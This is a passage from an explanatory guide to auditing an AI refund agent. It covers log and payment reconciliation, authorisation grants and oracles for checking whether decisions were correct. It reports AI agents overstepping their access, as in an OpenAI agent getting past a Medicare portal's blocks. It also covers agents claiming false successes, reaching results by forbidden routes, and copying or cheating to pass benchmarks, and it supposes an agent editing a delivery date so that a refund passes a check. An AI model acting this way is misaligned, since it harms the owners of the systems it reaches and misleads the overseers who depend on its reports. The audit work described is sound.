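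In the hypothetical month, the agent's log has 9,000 approved refunds and the processor's record has 9,004. An auditor who compared only the totals would see a difference of four, but one who matched the entries would find 24 that appear in only one of the two records.

| Where the refund appears | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Both records | 8,990 | The case number and amount agree |
| Log only | 10 | The processor never paid |
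| Processor only | 11 | A staff member paid through the agent's account |
| Processor only | 3 | The processor paid twice after a time-out |

All 24 are below $200. The 600 large refunds appear in both records, so the auditor can use that list to test the grants.

For the 10 refunds that appear only in the log, she first applies the timing rule she agreed before the audit and checks whether the processor paid them early the next month. It did not, so these refunds were approved but not paid. Each is a false success if the agent also told the customer that the refund had gone through.

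How such entries arise depends partly on when the harness writes them. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) describes an audit trail with an entry before each action, another after it and a third if an error occurs. An entry from before the payment shows only that the agent was about to pay. If the retailer's harness kept all three kinds of entry, the auditor could pick out approvals with no entry for a completed payment. She would still need the processor's record, because after a time-out the payment may or may not have gone through.

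Time-outs caused the three duplicates. In each case, the harness sent a payment request, received no answer and sent the request again. The processor paid both, so the retailer overpaid three customers. The log has only one approval for each refund, so the second payment has no matching approval. The auditor can recognise these cases because each second payment has the same order number and amount as an earlier one.

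The other 11 are harder to explain. In a similar example from Zhao's teaching case, a mail gateway recorded four emails from the agent's account, but the log recorded three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao treats that email as undecidable until another record identifies the sender. If the processor's access records link the 11 refunds to a staff member's computer, and the retailer's staff rota confirms who was using it, the refunds are not the agent's decisions and fall outside the audit of its work. Sharing the account is still a failure of control, which the auditor reports separately. Without the access records, she could not rule out that the agent made the refunds itself.

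Excluding the staff member's refunds, the agent's system caused 8,993 payments, and the log covers 8,990 of them, or 99.97 per cent. This suggests that the log is nearly complete for payments, but the auditor could measure its coverage only because she had the processor's record to compare it with. Claim 1, that the log and the payments agree, is still contradicted, because she found 10 approvals without a payment and 3 payments without an approval of their own.

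### Refusals and the request queue

This matching cannot reveal a refusal that the harness failed to log, because a refusal leaves no payment to match. The audit could therefore miss a wrongful refusal.

The auditor has to start from the requests instead of the log. Customers submit refund requests through a form or a help desk, and that software numbers each request and queues it before the agent sees it. The auditor gets the month's queue and checks that each request has exactly one logged decision. If a request has no decision, either the agent ignored it or the harness lost the entry. If a decision has no request, the log may contain an invented case, or the request may have come in by another route.

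She can check the log against the payment record. If the queue holds 12,000 requests, 8,990 of them should have a matched payment. The remaining 3,010 should be the 3,000 logged refusals and the 10 approvals that the processor never paid. A 3,011th request without a payment would be missing from the log.

Once she has the full list of refusals, she can test whether they were right. This matching does not distinguish wrong refusals from correct ones. The queue only ensures that both are available for review.

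The queue needs the same scrutiny as any other independent record. It is useful only if the agent and its team can't delete or merge requests. Gaps in the numbering would be a warning sign. The auditor can also check whether the queue contains the requests of customers who complained that they never got an answer. If customers can ask for refunds by phone, she needs the call records as well, because the queue will lack any request that nobody typed in.

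### Gates that record before they act

Some designers propose to prevent gaps by recording each action before it runs. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that checks every tool call against the agent's permissions and its earlier actions. For each call it allows, the gateway first commits an entry to an append-only store. If it can't reach the store, it blocks the call. Muruaga concludes that the audit trail is complete because no action can run without evidence.

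This follows only if every action has to pass through the gateway, which he assumes in his design. He also treats the gateway and the store as trusted, so the guarantee does not cover an attacker who controls either. In his tests, the gateway blocked an action when the store was unavailable. That is good evidence that the gateway blocks actions when it should, but it does not show that every action has to pass through it.

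The refund case shows how far the guarantee extends. Suppose the retailer had put such a gateway in front of the agent's payment tool:

- The gateway would have no entry for the staff member's 11 refunds, because those went straight to the processor.
- It would have entries for the 10 unpaid refunds if the harness had sent the requests, although no money moved.
- It would have two entries for each of the three duplicates if the harness sent its second request through the gateway. If software between the gateway and the processor repeated the request, there would be only one.

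Muruaga is also inconsistent about how the record is made. In one passage the gateway commits the entry before the action runs, while in another it only has to confirm that the store is reachable. With the weaker check, the store could fail after the check but before the entry is written. He reports that his checks take at most 0.24 milliseconds in 99 per cent of cases, but this excludes the time to write to the store. A retailer that insists on a confirmed entry before every payment can expect a longer delay.

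A gate is still worth having if the retailer closes the other routes. The retailer can give the processor key only to the gateway and give staff their own accounts. The processor can then reject any automated payment request that does not come from the gateway. The auditor should test this by reconciling the gateway's entries with the processor's record. A payment by the agent with no gateway entry would prove that the agent can bypass the gate.

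## Checking that each decision was authorised

The payment processor's record confirms that the refund agent paid all 600 refunds above $200 in the hypothetical month, but it can't show whether anyone authorised them. The auditor needs the authorisation server's grant log to check that.

Claim 2 states that a person approved a grant before each payment and that the grant named the order and the amount. A credential that lets the agent pay refunds of any size, such as a key to the processor's system, is not enough to show this. Neither is a manager's click on "yes" in a chat window, though people often mistake both for permission.

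### Access without permission

A payment processor key that works for a $20 refund usually works for a $2,000 one. A successful refund therefore shows that the agent had access to the processor, but not that anyone approved the amount.

An agent may even get access that nobody gave it. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent had found a way around the portal's blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later explained that the agent had made the server carry out instructions sent through a public page, without an account or password. The company found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, and the government called the impact relatively minor.

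Services Australia, the agency that owns the portal, learned of this only from OpenAI. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives the dates from documents tabled in parliament. The agent got in on 19 June, and OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September, 83 days after the agent got in, and staff noticed the email the following afternoon. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thinks it better to notify people with partial information, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Kwon also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the access without the email. Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus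 Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

An auditor who checks grants for a list of payments would miss an incident like this, because it involves no payment. Claim 2 could still be true even if the refund agent opened the orders of customers who had never asked for a refund. The auditor can search the agent's log for requests that another system refused, and then look at what the agent did next. The retailer should also decide in advance who will notify the owner of an affected system, and how soon.

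### How an authorisation server issues a grant

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework for giving software limited access to a service on someone's behalf. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply it to agents. The paper uses the term Agent Identity Management System (AIMS) for the whole set of functions that manage an agent's identity and permissions.

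Suppose a manager approves the $240 espresso machine refund. Under OAuth's usual procedure for a person who delegates to an agent, this takes five steps:

1. The agent sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server with a request for permission.
2. The manager signs in to the server and approves the request. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a sign-in method that resists phishing, such as a passkey.
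3. The server returns a code to the agent.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token. The token identifies the agent, the manager and the scope of the permission.
5. The agent presents the token with its payment request. The service that receives the request checks the token, or asks the authorisation server whether it is still valid, before it decides whether to pay.

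The server can also send a notification to an app on the manager's phone. Either way the manager answers the server directly, so the agent never handles the manager's password and the harness doesn't write the record of the approval.

An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, with no person involved. A valid token therefore doesn't show that a manager approved anything, so the auditor has to check how the agent got it. The policy in Zhao's email case expressly excludes grants that an agent obtains for itself.

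Many agent products pause before a sensitive step, such as a refund, and ask the user to confirm it in the product's own window. Kasselman and colleagues write that such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", and they require the developer to tie each one to a grant from the authorisation server. The harness usually records the confirmation, so a bug could make it record a click that never happened or attach a real click to the wrong refund.

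Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that the phone notification protocol they recommend doesn't fit well when an agent needs approval in the middle of a task, as the refund agent would. They expect this may take more design work. A separate IETF proposal, *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), would have the server issue a token once the user has confirmed the agent's stated proposal. The token could include a reference to the user's original prompt, which would let an auditor compare what the person asked for with what the agent proposed.

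At an IETF meeting in July 2026, the AIMS group asked the working group on workload identity to adopt its draft, according to the minutes. Several participants supported the request, but one objected that the draft conflated definitions. Zhao cites a first working-group version from September, which contains the same sentence about confirmations. The document is still a draft, and the retailer has no legal duty to follow it. Claim 2 requires a grant because the auditor and the retailer agreed on that wording.

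### From the manager's authority to the payment

A grant is only one link between the retailer's rules and a payment. For the $240 refund, the auditor has to check each of these:

| What the auditor checks | Record | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| The approver had the power to approve a refund of this size | Staff roles as they stood that day | The manager had moved to another department |
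| The approver was the person who signed in | The authorisation server's sign-in record | Two managers shared an account |
| The grant covers this order and amount | Grant log and payment record | The grant is for $210 and the payment is for $240 |
| The grant was valid when the agent paid | Grant log and payment record | The grant had expired or someone had withdrawn it |
| The agent that paid was the one with the permission | Grant log and the receiving service's access record | A different agent used the token |
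| The right version of R-4 applied | Policy history | A new version had come into force the day before |

The server's grant log records that an account approved a refund, but only the retailer can confirm that the account's holder had the power to do so. This first check is easy to skip because the log looks official. The auditor needs the list of roles from the day of the approval, since today's list may differ. She should also check that the approver did not request the refund. Zhao notes that companies commonly separate the person who approves a payment from the person who makes it. An agent can weaken that separation if the employee who tells it to pay also approves the grant.

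Checking whether a grant had expired requires comparing times from two clocks. The receipt for the $240 refund shows that the server issued the grant at 10:05:12 and the harness sent the payment request at 10:32:07, almost 27 minutes later. If the grant had been valid for only 15 minutes, the payment would have been unauthorised, even though the manager had approved the right order and amount.

Kasselman and colleagues require services to stop accepting a permission once someone has withdrawn it, even if the service has stored an earlier decision to allow it. They let each company decide what its policy says, but expect the company to keep numbered versions that others can review. Without those versions, the auditor can't show which limit applied on the day of the decision.

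### When an agent delegates to another agent

The chain gets longer if the refund agent passes the payment to a sub-agent. Muruaga argues that authority should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. In his scheme a scope has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it must avoid (X). When an agent delegates, a system outside the model combines the agent's scope with the scope of the sub-agent's role:

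S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent gets only the permissions that appear in both scopes, and must follow every prohibition in either. If the refund agent may read orders and pay refunds, and the sub-agent's role allows it to pay refunds and send emails, the sub-agent may only pay refunds.

OAuth's token exchange extension can record a chain of agents acting for one another. But Muruaga points out that recording the chain does not narrow the permission at each step. An auditor may therefore find that the chain is recorded correctly but the sub-agent had all the main agent's permissions.

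The agent's name may also be missing from the record. At the July IETF meeting, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use the credentials of the agent that started them, so all their requests seem to the receiving service to come from the main agent. Other participants replied that existing OAuth features could prevent this sharing, so it may be a fault of particular deployments. Where it happens, the auditor can't tell from the service's record which agent made the payment. Carleton (2026), in *Workload Authorization Grant*, proposes giving each agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns, so that an old grant can't appear to cover a newer agent with the same name.

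Permissions can also fail in combination. Muruaga gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and send external email, and uses both permissions to leak a document. Similarly, a refund agent could pay two refunds of $150 on one order, each below R-4's limit. Muruaga's scheme would not catch this without a further rule, because it restricts types of action and leaves other tools to check amounts. The retailer would need a control that adds up the refunds on each order.

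There is some evidence that narrower permissions work. Muruaga inserted attackers' tool calls directly into agents' runs, so the result did not depend on whether a model resisted manipulation. On one benchmark, his checks cut the success rate of data theft from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero. They also blocked legitimate work, which lowered the agents' task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. A retailer that narrows permissions should expect some legitimate refunds to stall.

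### Why the approval must name the amount

Suppose the grant log shows that a manager approved "a refund on order 58213" but omits the amount. The manager may have approved a $240 refund, or may have approved $40 before the agent paid $240. The records would be the same in both cases, so the auditor can't tell which happened.

Zhao proves a general version of this. If a policy requires a person to approve certain values, and the independent records omit one of them for even one action, a rule that is never wrong cannot return "supported". The proof uses the same reasoning as his argument about actions missing from a log. Adding the amount to the agent's own log would not help, because the team under audit could have written that entry in either history.

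The values that matter are the ones that determine the action's effect. For an email, these are the recipient and the attachment. For a refund, they are the order, the amount and the card or account that receives the money. R-4 requires approval of the order and amount but does not mention the destination, so a $240 refund to a stranger's card would still match its grant. The auditor can't count that as a breach of claim 2, but she can report the gap, and the retailer can add the destination to the next version of R-4.

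She should compare the grant with the amount the processor paid, since the agent's log may be wrong. In Zhao's email case, the mail gateway computed its own hash of the attachment it delivered, and that hash matched the one in the grant. As with the logged approvals, each grant should match only one payment.

The AIMS draft only partly helps with checking that a decision was authorised. Its minimum audit fields include the agent, the person it acts for, the action requested and the decision, but not the action's values, so a log could meet the minimum and still record "pay refund" without an amount. Zhao suggests adding these values to the list.

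Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, short-lived tokens that are each for a single transaction. If someone steals a token issued for a $240 payment, they can't use it to pay $2,400. The token prevents changes to the amount after the server issues it. But the server may have taken the amount from the agent's request, so the auditor still needs the grant to know what the manager approved.

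### Checking the 600 large refunds

The auditor starts with the 600 refunds above $200 in the processor's record and looks for a grant for each one.

| Refunds | Grant log | Other evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 597 | A valid grant for the order and amount, issued before payment | None needed | The refund meets claim 2 |
| 2 | Complete for the relevant period, with no matching grant | A chat confirmation under a manager's account | The refund breaks claim 2 |
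| 1 | The retailer lost the log for the relevant hour | No surviving record of approval | Undecidable |

Either of the two refunds with only a chat confirmation is enough to contradict claim 2, whatever happened in the lost hour.

But the retailer lost an hour of the grant log, so she first has to show that the log is complete for the period when each of the two refunds could have been approved. A manager might approve a refund hours before the agent pays it, so checking only the minute of payment could miss the grant. She checks the log from the customer's request to the payment, because nobody could have approved the refund before the customer asked for it. The lost hour falls outside this period for both refunds, so it can't have contained a grant for either one.

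Her finding on the two refunds should be only that the harness recorded a confirmation under a manager's account and the authorisation server issued no grant. She can't conclude that the manager objected to the refunds or never saw them. If the manager now says the approval was genuine, the retailer may decide to stand by the payments. But a grant issued today would not change the verdict, because claim 2 requires approval before payment.

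She looks for another copy of the permission for the refund in the lost hour. The service that received the payment request may have kept the signed token, which she could verify with the authorisation server's public key. But Kasselman and colleagues say services should log an identifier or a hash rather than the complete token, because a thief could use a stored token. An identifier alone would show that the agent presented a token but not what the token allowed. If she finds nothing better, the refund stays undecidable, and she reports the lost log separately.

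The lost hour could affect the other 597 refunds too, because someone might have withdrawn a grant during that hour. She can ask for the final status of any grant that was open at the time.

### A right result without permission

The retailer may object that both customers were owed their money. Even if they were, that shows only that the decisions were correct, not that the agent was authorised to make them. An agent can reach the right result by a route that its rules forbid, which *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) calls corrupt success. In false success, which Advani studied, the agent instead reports a result it did not achieve.

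Cao and colleagues ran three models on the airline and retail tasks of tau-bench, the predecessor of the benchmark Advani used. Both benchmarks judge success mainly by the system's final state. The researchers then gave GPT-5 each conversation, the policy and the expected solution, and had it look for six kinds of violation. They counted a success as corrupt if it had at least one violation.

| Model | Corrupt share of retail successes | Corrupt share of airline successes | Actions against policy, as a share of airline violations |
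|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% | 35% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 56% | 38% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 76% | 78% | 24% |

Most of the violations were things the agent told the customer, such as an invented rule or a wrong price, or failures to follow the customer's wishes, so these figures do not mean that agents acted without permission in 27 to 78 per cent of successful runs. Actions against policy made up about a third of GPT-5's airline violations. If most of its corrupt runs had only one violation, roughly a tenth of its airline successes involved a forbidden action, which is still far too many for a reviewer to rely on final results alone.

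The group checked all 131 airline runs labelled corrupt by hand and confirmed about 94 per cent of them. It did not check by hand the runs that GPT-5 had passed, so GPT-5 may have missed some violations, including its own. The group also treated every violation as equally serious. The three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better or worse.

For the refund agent, good results on correctness can't make up for a failure on claim 2. If the auditor later finds that both customers deserved their refunds, the retailer has lost no money on them. But it now knows that its agent can pay a large refund without a grant, and the next such refund may not be deserved.

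### Approving refunds one at a time or in batches

The retailer could ask managers to approve every large refund individually. It already needs about 20 such approvals a day. People who supervise automated systems can develop automation bias, a tendency to accept the system's proposals without checking them properly. Zhao argues that approving each action separately may encourage this bias, and prefers to have a person approve a defined batch through the authorisation server.

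A batch can satisfy R-4 if it is specific enough. The manager could approve one grant each afternoon that lists 20 orders and the amount for each, and the auditor could match every payment to a line in the list. A grant for "any refund up to $500 this week" would fail because it doesn't specify the orders or their amounts. The server should close each batch once the manager approves it, so nobody can add a refund later.

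Zhao did not measure automation bias, so his argument is a reason to try batches rather than evidence that they work better. A long list could cause the same bias, and one careless click would then approve 20 refunds instead of one. The retailer could compare the two methods by planting requests with obvious faults, such as a refund for an order the customer never paid for, and counting how many the managers approve. It would have to prevent the processor from paying the planted requests.

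Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses the same problem for high-risk systems by requiring that the people who oversee them be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Like the Act's logging duties, this duty does not yet apply, and it probably would not cover the refund agent. Zhao points out that a log of confirmations is not evidence that the overseers understood the limitations or were aware of the bias.

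A grant has the same limit, because it doesn't show whether the person reviewed what they approved. In his constructed email case, the server recorded the approval three seconds before the agent sent the email, but the log doesn't show whether the person had opened the attachment. The retailer's server could record when it displayed each request. An approval one second later would give the auditor good reason to doubt that the manager had read the request, but a gap of five minutes might only mean that the manager was on the phone. For the 597 refunds, the auditor can therefore state that a person with authority approved the order and amount before payment, but not that a manager reviewed the customer's case.

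## Checking that each decision was correct

The grants in the hypothetical case don't show whether the refund agent decided correctly. To test that, the auditor needs a source for the right answers, and nobody has a list of all 12,000.

Software testers call the difficulty of checking whether an outcome is right the oracle problem. An oracle is any procedure that makes this check without relying on the agent's word. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, dates the term "test oracle" to 1978 and compares real oracles with an imaginary one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer. Write D(a) if the oracle accepts decision a, and G(a) if a really is right. The oracle is sound if D(a) implies G(a), so that it never passes a wrong decision. It is complete if G(a) implies D(a), so that it never rejects a right one. In general an oracle cannot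 be both. An unsound oracle would let a wrong refusal through to closeout, while an incomplete one would count good decisions as the agent's errors.

Two oracles, or methods of judging whether an output is correct, can reach the same verdict on very different grounds. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) suggests asking what one would cite to defend the verdict. It reviews 83 studies of oracles that language models write or operate, and finds that just over half of these oracles had no specification of correct behaviour. If a customer disputes a refusal, pointing out that the policy allows 30 days and the customer took 35 is a better defence than saying the model judged the refusal correct.

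### Final states, rules and reference answers

The most direct check is to inspect the system after the agent has acted. For a $90 refund on a broken lamp, the auditor looks for $90 in the payment processor's record and a closed return in the order database. This kind of check exposed the false successes that Advani counted. But it covers only the places someone thought to inspect. If the agent also cancelled the customer's other order, the auditor would still find the correct refund and a closed return, and would miss the cancellation.

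The auditor can look for side effects by comparing the customer's whole account before and after the refund. But a strict comparison can also reject good work. Cao and colleagues found that tau-bench, a customer service benchmark, sometimes gave contradictory results when an agent took a legitimate alternative route. A detailed check accepted the route, while a comparison of the whole database penalised the agent for changing anything.

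Checking a decision from the final state also requires knowing what that state should be, because a refused refund leaves the payment record unchanged whether the refusal was right or wrong. A program that applies R-4 to the order can supply the expected answer. For example, if R-4 allows 30 days to return a toaster and the customer took 35, the expected answer is a refusal. The program can check every request at almost no cost, but it misses anything the written rules leave out, and it will be wrong wherever its facts or its copy of the rules are wrong.

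The program should also be independent of the agent. If a developer copied the program's rules from the agent's prompt, a mistake in the prompt would lead both to the same wrong answer. Mughal and Bilal rank an independently developed program as the strongest reference and several programs written by the same language model as the weakest.

A reference answer is one that somebody decided on beforehand. Suppose a manufacturer recalls a kettle and the retailer's legal team lists every order that is due a $60 refund. The auditor can compare the agent's decisions with the list. This works well if each request has only one right answer, but if a customer asked for a replacement kettle and the agent sent one, the auditor would wrongly count that decision as an error.

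Frochte and Schmidt (2026), in *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, met this problem when they asked AI agents to build simulations of physical devices. The passing simulations of a battery-driven motor had at least thirteen different structures, so they accepted any answer within a permitted set instead of requiring a match with one reference. For the recalled kettle, the permitted answers could be a $60 refund or a replacement.

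### Related cases, later outcomes and expert judgement

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know the right answer to either of two requests, but knows that the answers must agree. Testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. Two customers who report the same fault in the same model of blender the same number of days after delivery should get the same decision, even if one writes much better than the other. If the decisions differ, at least one is wrong or some other fact separates the cases. *Simulation-Driven Automated End-to-End Test and Oracle Inference* (2023) notes that such relations capture only some properties of a right answer. For example, an agent that wrongly refused both customers would pass this check.

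An invariant is a condition that every correct answer must meet. Checking one has the same limitation but can expose errors that other checks miss. One of the motor simulations in Frochte and Schmidt's study matched the measurements almost to the limit of the sensor noise and passed five experiments that no agent had seen. But in one experiment the simulated motor took in 32.9 kilojoules of electrical energy and delivered 62.1 kilojoules of mechanical energy, which is physically impossible. The agent had entered one physical constant as two separate numbers, and the errors cancelled out in everything the researchers measured. A simple energy balance exposed the mistake. For refunds, a useful invariant is that the total refunded on an order never exceeds what the customer paid.

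Later outcomes can also reveal errors. If a customer appeals a refusal and a manager overturns it, the refusal was probably wrong, although the manager may have overturned it as a gesture of goodwill. Many errors never lead to an appeal, because customers who received money by mistake have no reason to appeal and many people with a good case give up. Appeals also arrive late, often after closeout. A month without successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that the refusals were right.

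That leaves expert judgement, which Barr and colleagues describe as the final source when no automated oracle is adequate. A reviewer who looks at photographs of a scratched coffee machine can use knowledge that nobody wrote into R-4, such as how the machine looks when it leaves the factory. But reviewers disagree. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that a software system has a single true oracle, because one engineer's may differ from another's. The auditor can have two people judge each case separately, without seeing the agent's decision, and send the cases they disagree on to a third. Because people are slow, she can have them review just a sample, or try a language model as the judge, which raises separate questions of reliability.

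### Decisions that were right by luck

An agent can reach the right answer without good grounds. If it approves a claim for a cracked kettle without opening the photograph, and the kettle is cracked, all of these oracles will pass the decision. Cao and colleagues also found accidental successes in tau-bench. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action, but the benchmark still counted the run as a success.

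Repeated trials show how much a single result can depend on chance. GPT-5 attempted each airline task four times. It succeeded at least once on 74 per cent of the tasks, but on all four attempts for only 44 per cent. On the remaining 30 per cent, it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, so a customer whose refund request is run only once could get either result.

At closeout, a decision that was correct by luck still counts as correct. If the log shows that the agent never opened the photograph, the auditor should report that separately, because the agent could get a later case wrong by skipping a photograph of a kettle with no defect.

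### Sorting the policy's requirements

Before choosing oracles, the auditor needs to know which requirements a program can settle. She can sort them in three steps:

1. Split each rule into separate conditions.
2. For each condition, ask whether a fixed procedure could settle it from recorded facts, without interpretation.
3. If so, find the field that holds each fact and establish who can write to it.

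*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) shows why splitting a rule matters, using the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Checking whether the disclosure was on time only requires comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict is "material" requires judgement. A program given the whole rule might pass every disclosure that mentions a conflict.

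The table sorts some conditions that R-4 might contain.

| Condition | What settles it | Source of the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asked within the return period | Comparison of dates | Request queue and carrier's delivery record |
| The refund is no more than the price paid | Comparison of amounts | Processor's record of the original payment |
| The item arrived damaged | Judgement | Photographs and messages |
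| The customer did not cause the damage | Judgement | Photographs and messages |

Splitting rules into separate conditions seems to increase the share that a program can check. In Rhodes's data on financial and AI regulation, 153 of 231 conditions were checkable, compared with 20 of 53 whole rules. The comparison is rough because a language model sorted the conditions while a person sorted the rules, and the rules came only from the financial regulator.

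The source of a fact matters because the agent itself fills in some fields. One rule in Rhodes's study forbids an agent from setting a field called "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. A program that checked this rule by reading the field would only confirm what the agent had written there. Rhodes therefore lets checks read only fields that the agent can't write. In the refund case, a check of "item condition" would have the same fault if the agent had filled in the condition itself.

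Giving a program a check that needs human judgment is a worse mistake than giving a person a check that a program could do. If the auditor sends a date comparison to a human reviewer, she wastes the reviewer's time, and someone will probably notice. If she has a program decide whether an item was "damaged" by looking only for an attached photograph, it will approve every claim that has one. Those approvals will look like any other pass, so nobody will have a reason to question them.

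The retailer could make more of R-4 checkable by rewriting it, for example by defining damage as a crack longer than a centimetre. Reviewers would then agree more often, but the policy would exclude a coffee machine that leaks through a shorter crack. Rhodes points to psychiatry, where more specific diagnostic criteria increased agreement between clinicians without making the diagnoses more valid. Leaving "damaged" as a judgement is better than replacing it with something that is easier to measure but that the retailer doesn't care about.

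### Models overstate what a program can check

Rhodes tested whether four language models (Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1) can do this sorting, using 73 criteria from the rules of one deployed credit agent. Of these, 49 were checkable by a fixed procedure and 24 needed judgement. GPT-4o misclassified 71 per cent of the 24 judgement criteria as checkable, Sonnet 62 per cent, Llama 46 per cent and Opus 29 per cent.

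Asking several models did not solve the problem, because all four agreed that 41 criteria were checkable and were wrong about seven of them. An auditor could not rely on the most cautious model either, because the ranking depended on the text. GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four on regulations, where it called only 1 per cent of the judgement criteria checkable, but the least cautious on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes thinks that models misjudge an agent's rules because the rules name data fields and so look mechanical.

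Longer instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often about regulations, but did not reduce disagreement about the credit agent's rules. On the regulatory criteria where the instructions produced new agreement, the models were right only 57.7 per cent of the time. Answering "checkable" every time would have scored 74.6 per cent.

All 73 criteria come from one agent, and only 24 of them need judgement, so the percentages have wide margins of error. The rule set marks 20 of those 24 for grading by both a program and a judge, and Rhodes counted them as needing judgement. If they count as checkable, only four judgement criteria remain, of which GPT-4o got three wrong and Opus one. The models are also old. Rhodes later added a small reasoning model, which did worse than the other four, but did not test a leading one.

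The exact percentages are therefore of little use, but the tendency is a good reason not to let a model do the sorting. Rhodes mainly addresses companies that must apply thousands of outside rules while their agents run. The retailer has only one policy, so a person who knows R-4 can sort its conditions once, before the month begins.

### Oracles that reject correct work

An oracle can also be wrong about a requirement that a program can check. In SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, a model gets a description of a fault in a real open-source project and has to change the code to fix it. Tests that the model can't see then determine whether the change is marked correct. Three experts had already reviewed each of the 1,699 candidates for the benchmark's 500 problems and removed those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

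The audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, covered 138 of these problems. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4 per cent of the problems:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests were too narrow. One required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so a correct repair under any other name failed.
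- In 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two others.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

OpenAI chose these 138 problems because its model o3 often failed them, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. If none of the other 362 problems had a fault, the share of faulty problems across the benchmark would be about 16 per cent, which is still high for tests that experts had already reviewed. Choosing problems that o3 failed was also much more likely to find tests that reject correct work than tests that accept wrong work, because a model passes the second kind.

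In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. In July OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30 per cent of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks were also broken. OpenAI then withdrew its endorsement, as The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports.

A refund checker can have the same faults. It would be too narrow if it accepted only refunds to the original card, although R-4 also allows store credit, and too wide if it required a photograph for every return, although R-4 requires one only when the customer reports damage.

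### Passes gained improperly

An oracle can also pass an agent that reached the right answer in a way the test was meant to rule out. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because, according to The Decoder, some models had copied solutions from the projects' change histories instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI found a related problem in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it already knew the setting from a later version of the software.

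How an evaluator scores passes obtained by cheating can greatly change the result. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating.

If the refund agent can edit an order's delivery date, it could change it to a later date so that a late return falls within the return period, and a program that checks the edited date would wrongly pass the refund. The auditor can prevent this false pass by taking the date from the carrier's record. She should also decide before the test how to treat tampering. It makes sense to judge the refund against the true date and report the edit as a separate breach, even if the refund was due anyway.

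### Testing the checker

The auditor should test a checker, or oracle, before relying on it. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers most often judge an oracle by how closely it resembles a known one, rather than by whether it catches deliberately planted errors. Resemblance is a weak test because a copy of a faulty oracle would pass it.

She can test the refund checker in five steps:

1. **Collect known-good cases.** People who know R-4 settle a set of requests by hand, without using the checker. The set should include approvals and refusals, every condition that the checker covers, and cases on the boundary, such as a return on day 30.
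2. **Plant errors.** She copies these cases and changes one thing in each copy. She might raise the refund by a cent, approve a return from day 31 or turn a correct approval into a refusal.
3. **Run both sets and count the errors separately.** A planted error that the checker passes shows that it is unsound, and a good case that it rejects shows that it is incomplete. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference.
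4. **Repair the checker and repeat with new cases.** A developer who has seen the first set may fix only those cases.
5. **Keep checking during the real run.** She investigates every mismatch without assuming that the agent is at fault, and works through a few matches by hand.

Rhodes used similar tests on checks that a language model had written. He changed a fact to see whether the verdict ever changed, and reworded the record without changing its meaning to see whether the verdict stayed the same. These tests rejected five of the seven criteria that all four models had wrongly called checkable. Three of the 20 criteria whose checks passed still needed judgement. One check covered only one of the three conditions in its rule, so the auditor should plant an error for every condition.

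Planted errors cover only the kinds of mistakes that somebody has thought of. Frochte and Schmidt added their energy-balance check only after a simulation that created energy had passed the earlier checks, and then applied it to every relevant delivery. If a customer's complaint reveals a new kind of mistake, the auditor should likewise add a test for it and recheck the whole month's decisions.

### The refund agent's 18 mismatches

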